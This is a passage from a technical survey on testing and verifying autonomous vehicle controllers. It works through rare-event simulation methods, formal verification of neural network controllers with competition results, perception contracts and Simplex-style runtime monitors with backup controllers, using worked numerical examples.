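The true crash probability is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per cut-in. Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 cut-ins, half of them very close and half with braking. Each kind has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The tester can expect 50 crashes in the very close cut-ins and 100 in those with braking, which gives an estimate of 150 × 0.0002/1,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵. The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Plain simulation would need nearly 6 million runs to match that precision.

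Suppose the tester does not realise that braking matters, makes nearly all of the 1,000 cut-ins very close, and gives braking cut-ins a share of only 0.00001. About 100 runs crash, each with a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is 1 × 10⁻⁵. This is a third of the true value, yet the apparent standard error is only 10%. In about 998 of 1,000 such tests, nothing would reveal the mistake. In the other two, a braking cut-in would cause a crash with a weight of 10, and the estimate would jump to about 1%, more than 300 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all the tests, but that does not help a tester who runs only one.

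Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the jumps with a known precaution, a "defensive mixture" in which a fixed share of the runs still comes from *p*(*x*). If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. They also derive an upper bound on *P* that holds with confidence 1 − *β* after *n* runs:

*P* ≤ estimate + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*n*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*)/(3(*n* − 1)),

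where *V* is the observed variance of the weighted results and *W* is the largest possible weight. With *W* = 2 and 95% confidence, the last term is about 17/*n*. After 1,000 runs, the bound on the truck's crash probability could therefore not be lower than 1.7%, however precise the estimate looked. Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated quadrotor that violated its height limits in about 1.37% of runs. A million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. That is a small gain, and on a failure that is not rare.

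A tester seldom knows beforehand where the failures lie, so they have to learn *q* from simulation. In the cross-entropy method, the tester starts with a *q* close to *p*, runs a batch, picks out the 1% to 20% of runs that came closest to failing, adjusts *q* to resemble them and repeats. Usually *q* has a simple shape, such as a bell curve, which may not fit several separate kinds of failure. In one scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), where sensor noise caused collisions, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two kinds and far too many of a relatively rare kind between them.

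### Testing with trained traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) makes the best-known claim of a large speed-up. It applies importance sampling to the behaviour of surrounding traffic. In the simulator, the other cars drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them perform a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Because the network sets the probability of each hostile manoeuvre, the tester can calculate the weight of every crash.

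The network was hard to train because most moments of driving contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. In one experiment this discarded 99.3% of all time steps. For a simulated two-lane highway, they then needed about 91,000 test runs of 400 metres each, not counting training runs, to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Testing in natural traffic took 190 million runs, about 2,100 times as many. They also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

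To check the faster method, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic. The weighted crash rates agreed with those results, both in total and by type of crash. In another version they reported, the network learned only from traffic it controlled. It produced many crashes during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low, which would have been hard to notice without the slower tests in natural traffic. The method varied only traffic and road layout, so the estimated rate leaves out crashes that begin with rain or a dirty camera.

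Later work has tried to make such methods more flexible. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. Other researchers have worked on methods that need no explicit *q*, or have moved from academic driving programs to commercial ones.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Corso and colleagues describe under the name multilevel splitting, replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. A collision is rare, but coming within 20 metres of another vehicle is not, and of the runs that come within 20 metres, a fair share come within 10. The procedure is as follows:

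1. Draw, say, 1,000 disturbances from *p*(*x*), run them and sort the runs by miss distance.
2. Set a threshold so that the closest 10% of runs fall below it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving disturbances until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, in steps that respect *p*(*x*), and reject any change that takes the miss distance back above the threshold.
5. Sort the new runs, set a lower threshold and repeat until the threshold reaches zero, which is a collision.
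6. Multiply the fractions that passed each threshold.

If 10% of runs pass at each of five thresholds and 30% of the last batch collide, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁶. With one change per copy, this takes 6,000 runs. If the runs in each batch were independent, the standard error would be about 22%, and plain simulation would need about 7 million runs to match it. In practice the error is larger because the runs in a batch are altered copies of one another. Testers usually make several changes per copy to reduce the resemblance.

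The method depends on the miss distance giving early warning of a failure. If a truck sometimes fails to detect a stationary car, its near misses with moving cars do not lead the search towards that fault, and the early batches may discard every run that contained it. *SCARCE* (2026) identifies the need for experts to design these intermediate events as the bottleneck of classical subset simulation, and proposes learning the events from data instead.

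Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented recent research on testing to 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. The practitioners said they already used methods similar to this technique in their scenario testing, and saw the number of variables needed to describe a scenario as the main limitation.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning agent takes the role of the environment and chooses a disturbance at each time step. The simulator advances by one step, the controller responds, and the agent receives a reward. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define the reward by three cases. Leaving out optional terms and adjusting the signs, they are:

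- 0 if the system has failed;
- a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, usually increased by the miss distance so that the agent learns to get closer;
- log *p*(*a*) at every other step, where *a* is the disturbance the agent chose.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total reward for a run that ends in failure is the natural logarithm of the probability of its disturbances. Suppose one crash needs a single sensor error with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and another needs four errors in a row with a probability of 0.1 each. The rewards are −18.4 and −9.2, so the agent learns to produce the second crash. A run without a crash might score −10,000, so even a very unlikely crash scores higher than no crash.

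*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method to search for near mid-air collisions in simulations of ACAS X prototypes. The FAA was developing ACAS X as a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Two aircraft had a near collision if they passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The simulator was too complicated to control directly, so the agent chose only the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generators. The testers reported the results to the developers. ACAS X later became an international standard and is now in use.

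Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. The total probability of failure can be much higher, because a million different failures with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each add up to one in a thousand. The search can also settle on a failure that is only the most likely of those nearby. Adaptive stress testing is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not estimate the total probability of failure, which a risk target requires.

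### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling is designed to reproduce the whole failure distribution, not just its peak. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Delecki and colleagues train the network on disturbances, each labelled with the resulting miss distance, so that it can generate disturbances for a requested miss distance.

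Training begins with ordinary runs drawn from *p*(*x*). The tester then requests disturbances with miss distances between the current threshold and failure, simulates them and records their actual miss distances. Next, the tester lowers the threshold to include only the closest 30% to 50% of the new runs and retrains the network on all runs so far that fall below a threshold. The cycle repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

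Delecki and colleagues compared diffusion sampling with stress testing and the cross-entropy method, giving each the same number of simulations. On the moon lander, 91% of the stress-testing runs ended in failure, but these failures resembled only 3% of the reference failures collected by plain simulation, a share called coverage. With diffusion sampling, 67% of the runs failed and coverage was 88%. The gap in coverage was wider for the automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, at 0.2% for stress testing and 98% for diffusion sampling. A high share of failing runs is therefore a poor measure of how well a method has explored the ways a system can fail. Diffusion sampling does not directly produce a failure probability, which would require a weight for each sample.

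### Torc's trucking planner

Most demonstrations of these methods used simple driving programs that crash often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests on the commercial planner of Torc Robotics, an American self-driving truck developer that supported the study. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

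| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random simulation | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Both search methods had also used 1,000 training runs. The commercial planner was much harder to make crash than a standard academic driving model, which crashed in 40.1% of random runs.

These percentages are the shares of runs that crashed when an algorithm chose the noise to cause a crash, not failure rates of Torc's trucks on the road. Warner and colleagues do not convert them into a probability. The absence of crashes in 2,000 random runs is more informative about risk because, by the 3/*n* rule, it puts the collision probability below about 0.15% per cut-in under the assumed noise.

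The high figure for stress testing also overstates its success, because the crashes largely repeated a few similar patterns. The agent added some noise that did not contribute to the crashes. Diffusion sampling produced fewer collisions, but they were more varied and much more likely under the noise model.

Warner and colleagues classified the nine collisions from diffusion sampling by how hard the truck would have had to brake to prevent them. Four would have required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², which is beyond the truck's brakes, so they class these as unavoidable. The other five were planner failures, because the truck could have braked hard enough. This classification is based only on braking, so the planner might still have prevented the "unavoidable" collisions by keeping a larger gap earlier in the run.

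Torc's planner selects a path using a hierarchy of rules and then refines it by mathematical optimisation, so it is not a learned controller. On a real truck, learned perception might feed the planner, but the study includes it only as noise. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest errors that a safety requirement might permit, rather than measuring those of real sensors. The standard deviation of the assumed errors grows with distance and reaches 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The researchers argue that a sensor which meets the requirement should make the truck at least as safe as in the simulation.

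That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The model treats the errors at different time steps as independent, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. But a badly calibrated camera can be wrong in the same direction for a whole journey. Delecki and colleagues found that constant offsets like this made their simulated lander drift away from its pad. The model gives such an offset an extremely low probability, although it would be normal on a truck with a loose camera mount.

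### Errors in the simulator and the disturbance model

An error in *p*(*x*) passes directly into the estimate. If cut-ins followed by braking are twice as common as the invented example assumes, their contribution to the crash probability doubles, and extra runs will not reveal the error. Errors in the tails of a distribution affect the estimate more. Suppose a system fails when a bell-shaped sensor error exceeds five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.29 in a million. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the probability becomes 2.7 in a million, more than nine times as high.

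Errors in the simulator change which disturbances lead to failure. Dietrich and colleagues calculated a set of starting positions and speeds from which a following car should always be able to stop, assuming it could brake at 8 m/s². When they simulated the car with braking of only 3 m/s², about 0.85% of the supposedly safe starting points led to a collision.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of such differences. A simulator that makes driving easier than it really is creates false confidence, and one that makes it harder leads engineers to look for faults that do not exist. The review cites evidence that failures found in simulation carry over only partly to physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver assistance system. About three quarters of the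 studies propose ways to reduce the gap. But more realistic images or traffic do not by themselves show that a simulated test and a physical one would have the same outcome, and only 61 of the studies measured more than one kind of agreement, such as both sensor data and vehicle motion. The practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues also doubted the realism of many generated scenarios. When they rated 12 open questions about testing, the credibility of simulators received the third-highest score, 4.2 out of 5.

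One way to check a traffic simulator is to compare its crashes with accident records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* did this for a roundabout, using five years of police crash reports. The simulated crash rate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre and the real one 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, and the types and severity of crashes were similar. This is good evidence for the model of human traffic at that roundabout. The check is feasible there because crashes are about 100 times as frequent as the US average that Feng and colleagues cite. It does not test how a self-driving car would perceive or respond to that traffic.

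Engineers can also replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. Feng and colleagues used a real car in their track tests, so errors in a model of its brakes and steering could not affect the result, although the traffic was still virtual.

Another approach is to quantify the gap between the simulator and the real system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit, with a stated confidence, on how far the simulator's predicted next state can be from the real system's next state for each state and command. The uncertainty adds up across the variables that describe the machine, so 99% confidence for each of 12 variables guarantees only 88% confidence for all of them together.

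Real tests still have to compensate for a known gap between simulation and reality. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) trains candidate controllers in simulation and deploys one only if it passes a statistical test on data from the target environment. The paper proves that a larger gap between the two environments, or a smaller safety margin in simulation, raises the upper bound on how much of that data the test needs. Its experiments used a simulation as the target environment and trained the controllers in a separate, deliberately optimistic simulation.

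## Proving properties of neural network controllers

Tests and simulations sample a controller's behaviour, so they can miss an input that causes a failure. Formal verification covers every input in a chosen set. For a network on its own, the claim has the form "for every input in set *X*, the output lies in set *Y*". For a braking network, *X* could be every combination of a gap under 20 metres and a closing speed above 10 metres per second, and *Y* could be every command of at least half braking. A verification tool may prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*) or fail to do either.

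### Bounding a small network by hand

*X* contains infinitely many inputs, so a tool cannot test each one and instead calculates with ranges of values. Most networks that these tools check consist of ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Take an invented controller with one input *x*, which measures how urgently a car needs to brake, and one output *y*, the braking command as a fraction of full braking. It has two ReLU neurons, and an output neuron that subtracts one from the other:

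*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

Suppose *x* can be anywhere from −1 to 2, and the claim is that *y* never exceeds 1.2. This is true because *y* is 0 for negative *x*, rises to 1 as *x* rises to 1, and then stays at 1. Nobody can work this out by inspection for a network with thousands of neurons, so a tool has to calculate bounds.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes the lowest and highest values through each neuron. Here *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2, and *h*₂ between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim. The upper bound combines *h*₁ = 2 with *h*₂ = 0, which no single input can produce because the first requires *x* = 2 and the second requires *x* to be 1 or less.

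Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Over this range, *h*₁ is never above 2(*x* + 1)/3 and *h*₂ is never below 2(*x* − 1)/3. Subtracting gives

*y* ≤ 2(*x* + 1)/3 − 2(*x* − 1)/3 = 4/3.

The *x* cancels, and the bound falls from 2 to 1.33. Any slope between 0 and 1 would give a valid lower line for *h*₂, and tools search for the slope that gives the tightest bound, which here is 2/3.

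That is still above 1.2, so the tool splits the problem in two, using a technique called branch-and-bound. The natural split is at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below *x* = 1, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* equals *h*₁, which is at most 1. Above it, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Both halves satisfy the claim, so the proof is complete. If the bound for either half had still been above 1.2, the tool would have split that half again.

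Splitting takes a lot of computation because every neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as the factor that limited earlier tools.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. It chose its advice from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of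 conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and another was that it must advise a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

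Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It first solves the weighted sums and lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule. Then it repairs those neurons one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the same algorithm, notes that the algorithm can often disregard many of the ReLU conditions. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could. It proved some of the properties and found counterexamples to others. A counterexample gives developers an exact situation in which the advice breaks a rule, though it does not mean that two aircraft would collide.

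### What current tools can verify

Reluplex took from seconds to days per check, and some checks never finished. The same checks are now a routine part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of about two minutes per check. The properties hold in 139 checks and fail in 47. A deliberately simple entry that used linear relaxation without splitting proved only 54 of the 139.

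In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 checks (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. The largest are image classifiers, and the claims about them cover small sets of inputs, such as one photograph with slight changes to its pixels. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters, but the claims about it cover wide ranges of positions and speeds. The 94% also depends on which problems the participants proposed and voted for. The organisers of one benchmark selected 60 checks so as to include very hard ones, and the best tool solved 38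 of the 60.

Verification tools contain bugs too. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many proofs also treat numbers as exact, while the computer on a vehicle rounds them, so the deployed network might cross a limit if its output comes very close to it. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer can run two unrelated tools and leave a margin between the proved bound and the real limit.

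### From the network to the vehicle

A full set of ACAS Xu proofs would still not show that aircraft stay apart, because the rules apply to one output at a time, while a collision depends on a sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft responds. For example, a network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy the rule about an aircraft straight ahead, because it would never advise "clear of conflict", but the aircraft it controlled would fly almost directly towards the other one.

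Closed-loop reachability covers the whole sequence by calculating all the states that the machine can reach:

1. Choose the set of starting states.
2. Bound the network's commands over that set, using the methods above.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine can reach under those commands before the next command arrives.
4. Check whether the enclosure touches an unsafe state.
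5. Take the enclosed states at the end of the period as the new starting set, and repeat until the end of the chosen time span.

If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for that time span, provided the model is correct. If one does, the machine may still be safe, because an enclosure also contains states that the machine can never reach.

These extra states can accumulate quickly. Suppose a car starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at every step the network steers it back by half its offset. After ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. A tool that bounds the offset and the correction separately puts the offset between −1 and 1 metre and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This enclosure includes a car that is 1 metre too far left and steers further left, which this controller never does. The enclosure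 grows by half at every step and reaches 58 metres either side of the centre after ten steps.

Better tools avoid this by expressing both the state and the command as formulas in terms of the starting state, so that matching terms cancel, as *x* did in the braking example. They also split the starting set into smaller pieces. Both remedies take computing time, and neither removes the growth entirely.

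### Results for closed loops

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop problems. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons. These four problems show the spread of results:

| Problem | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
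| Quadrotor | Reach a target height and stay there, within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes; a third could not decide |
| Simple aeroplane | Keep sideways position and angles within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool could decide |

The slower quadrotor proof required splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure calculated by the tool CORA "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, proved the requirement for a range of starting speeds half as wide. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, since the controller and the motion are fairly simple. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones.

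Developers can train a controller so that it is easier to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, trained on single states, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

In one problem, VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, runs in a closed loop. One aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. The networks issue advice every second, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. When the pilot always responded with a mid-range acceleration, three tools proved that the requirement held for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot always chose the worst acceleration the rules allow, two tools could prove this only for the slowest descent.

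No controller could avoid the violations at 28.5 feet per second from these starting states. Under the problem's equations, even the hardest permitted climb brings the gap below 98 feet after two seconds. Before retraining a network because of a violation, an engineer therefore has to check whether any controller could have avoided it.

Small changes to the model can reverse a verification result. In a pendulum problem, three tools proved that a controller met the requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modeled the same controller as updating continuously and found a violation.

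A closed-loop proof therefore applies only if the machine starts inside the verified set, its commands arrive on schedule, and its brakes, mass and surroundings match the model, all of which have to be checked in operation. The proof also covers only a few seconds, unless the enclosure comes to lie entirely inside an earlier one, in which case it can be extended to unlimited time. Some runtime monitors repeat the calculation on board from the current state. Proving that a barrier function works over the whole range of states also covers unlimited time. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 checks of this kind, on problems with two to six state variables, and three tools solved them all.

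### Image models for camera-based controllers

The second step of the reachability calculation is difficult for a controller that works from camera images. No equation gives the exact image a camera will record at a given place in every kind of light and weather, so a tool cannot compute which images correspond to a set of vehicle positions.

One solution is to train a second network to produce the images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes this approach for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The second network generates an image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and feeds it directly to the controller. Together, the two networks form a single network with four inputs, which ordinary tools can analyse.

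In a related benchmark, a generator network produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The best tools in 2026 solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 checks, proving that the estimate stays within the limits in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator learned from photographs of a dry taxiway, the proof does not apply to reflections on a wet one. As it drives, the vehicle has to check whether the real images resemble the generated ones.

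### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois use an approach they call a perception contract, which avoids modelling the image (*How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Quanta Magazine, 2024). They first assume that the vehicle would be safe with perfect perception. Then they work out how large the perception error can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, and separately assess whether the network's error stays within that range.

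In the lane example, the car now steers back by half of the offset that its camera reports, which differs from the true offset by an error *e*. A true offset of *x* becomes *x* − (*x* + *e*)/2 = *x*/2 − *e*/2. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre and the error is never more than 1 metre, the new offset is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre, so the car stays within 1 metre forever. This proof does not depend on how the network processes images.

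The error bound rests on a different kind of evidence, which Mitra describes as a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a network meets the bounds. If the error stays within its limit in 99.9% of images and the camera takes ten images a second, the error will exceed the limit about once every 100 seconds on average. One such image will rarely cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers the car after it. The measured percentage also applies only to conditions like those in the test data, so the vehicle needs a way to detect conditions the data did not include, such as fog or glare.

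Mitra's team has used contracts to prove the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft. In January 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane later that year.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

A contract treats every error beyond the limit alike. A probabilistic model can take into account that a detector often misses an obstacle at long range and rarely at short range, and can turn this into a bound on the probability of a collision. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, do this for a car that brakes automatically when it detects a stationary obstacle. Their method has three steps:

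1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, count how often the detector finds the obstacle and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability.
3. Widen each interval, because detection can be better at one end of a bin than at the other. The amount comes from a smooth curve fitted to all the data.

Suppose one bin holds 4,000 images and the detector finds the obstacle in 90% of them. With about 40 bins and 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct, the interval for this bin is about 88.4% to 91.5%. If the fitted curve changes by 4 percentage points across the bin, the interval widens to 84.4% to 95.5%. Narrower bins reduce the widening in the third step but leave fewer images in each bin for the second step.

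A program called a model checker then follows every possible sequence of detections and misses, and finds the lowest and highest collision probabilities that the intervals allow. If the invented car can still stop after a detection in any of its next three images, the collision probability is at most 0.156³, or about 0.4%. Using the plain estimate of a 90% detection rate would give 0.1%.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with YOLO11 as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 data points from 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. For comparison, they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The method's calculated range for the crash probability contained this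 whole interval at every bin width tested. An earlier method, which used the plain estimates without confidence intervals, never produced a range containing the true value.

Crashes were very common in this experiment, so it gives little information about how useful the bounds would be near a realistic risk target. Limited data would be one obstacle, because each 5-metre bin would hold only about 4,300 images. Even if the detector missed nothing, the upper bound on its miss probability would still be about 0.2% per image.

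The bound is a theorem, but it holds only if the widening in the third step is large enough. Cleaveland and colleagues report that their case studies largely supported this condition. The model also assumes that detections in different images are independent once the distance is known. If low sun makes the detector miss the obstacle in one image, it will probably miss it in the next two as well, and the invented car's collision probability would be closer to 10% than to 0.4%. The confidence intervals also assume independence, but the 181,000 data points come from only 500 approaches, and neighbouring images are nearly identical. A vehicle that relied on such a bound would therefore have to record how long its detector's misses last, as well as how many there are.

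## Monitors that switch to a backup controller

Proofs about learned controllers still cover only small networks or short time spans. Until realistic learned systems can be completely verified, Zheng and colleagues recommend also enforcing safety at runtime with the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted backup controller can take over. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, repeat a common comparison with a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and second brakes. The instructor can let a poor driver practise as long as there is time to take over.

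### The parts and the switching condition

Hobbs and colleagues treat the monitor and the decision logic as separate components, alongside the learned controller and its backup. The monitor compares the state and the proposed command with the safety limits, and the decision logic selects the command that goes to the actuators. The backup controller continuously computes a safe response, so one is ready when the decision logic switches to the backup.

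Before each command, the monitor checks whether carrying it out until the next check would leave the machine in the backup's safe set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues call a command "unrecoverable" if it would take the machine out of this set. The decision logic blocks every such command and switches to the backup.

This rule keeps the machine safe whatever the learned controller does. Suppose a car starts in the safe set. If the proposed command would keep it there, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise the monitor substitutes the backup's command, which keeps the car in the set by definition. Either way, the car is still in the set at the next check, and the same reasoning applies at every later check. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller chose its command, so it holds even if that controller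 is badly trained or hostile.

The argument assumes that the monitor runs on time, the backup behaves as it did in its designers' analysis, and the model predicts the next state correctly. It also assumes that the machine's estimate of its current state is accurate, so some designs, such as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), apply the same structure to perception.

A monitor could easily achieve safety by always using the backup controller. Musau and colleagues note that the difficulty is letting the learned controller drive as much as possible while still switching to the backup in time to stay safe.

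### The switching distance for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

Switching 40 metres from the obstacle is too late, because braking does not begin at once. The monitor checks only at intervals, and the brakes take time to respond. If these delays add up to 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 6 metres at constant speed, and the required distance rises to 46 metres.

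During the delay, however, the learned controller's last command is still in effect, and it may be to accelerate. At an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car covers 6.1 metres in 0.3 seconds and reaches 20.9 metres per second, from which it needs 43.7 metres to stop:

20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² + 20.9²/(2 × 5) = 49.8 metres.

The monitor must switch at 49.8 metres. If it waited until 46 metres and the car was accelerating, the car would hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. The extra 3.8 metres are needed because the only assumption about the learned controller is that it cannot accelerate the car harder than the engine allows.

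### Explicit and implicit safe sets

The monitor needs a quick way to determine whether a state belongs to the safe set. One way is for engineers to work out the set in advance and describe it with a function *h* of the state *x*. This gives an explicit safe set:

safe set = all states *x* with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

For a car that is *d* metres from an obstacle, travelling at *v* metres per second and able to brake at 5 m/s², *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2 × 5), ignoring the delay. The monitor predicts the next state, calculates *h* once for that state and switches to the backup controller if the result is negative.

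For more complicated machines, engineers can rarely find a formula for the whole safe set. The available methods find only part of it, so the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, obtain a larger set for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They compute a separate set for each range of curvature, because a single set covering every possible bend would have to be small. The monitor then counts a state as safe only if it is safe for all the bends the robot may meet while recovering. Computing the sets in advance for one backup controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The onboard check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds.

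The alternative is an implicit safe set, for which nobody has to find a formula. The monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre on board, starting from the predicted next state. Let *φ*(*t*; *x*) be the state that the machine reaches after *t* seconds if it starts at *x* and the backup is in control. The state *x* is safe if two conditions hold:

- *φ*(*t*; *x*) is in the constraint set for every *t* from 0 to *T*.
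- *φ*(*T*; *x*) is in the backup set, a known set of states in which the backup can keep the machine safe forever.

For the car, the backup set contains the states in which the car is stopped clear of the obstacle. The second condition rules out simulations that end just before a crash. If the car starts braking 38 metres from the obstacle, a three-second simulation shows no collision, because the car has covered only 37.5 metres. But it is still moving at 5 metres per second and needs another 2.5 metres to stop.

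A monitor can usually simulate one manoeuvre even when computing the whole safe set is infeasible, and engineers can update the simulation easily if the machine or its surroundings change. However, the predictions become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer. The computer also checks the simulated path only at separate moments, so it can miss a brief violation between them. If the model is uncertain, the monitor has to compute a set that contains all the paths the machine might take, as in closed-loop reachability. Hobbs and colleagues point out that designers can combine the two approaches, because computing a larger backup set in advance shortens the simulation needed on board.

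### When control returns to the learned controller

An unlatched monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as its command is safe again. In the car example, the backup might brake for one control period, slowing the car enough that the remaining distance is sufficient. The learned controller then accelerates, and the monitor switches to the backup again. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. Safety filters, which adjust a command instead of replacing it, can intervene more smoothly.

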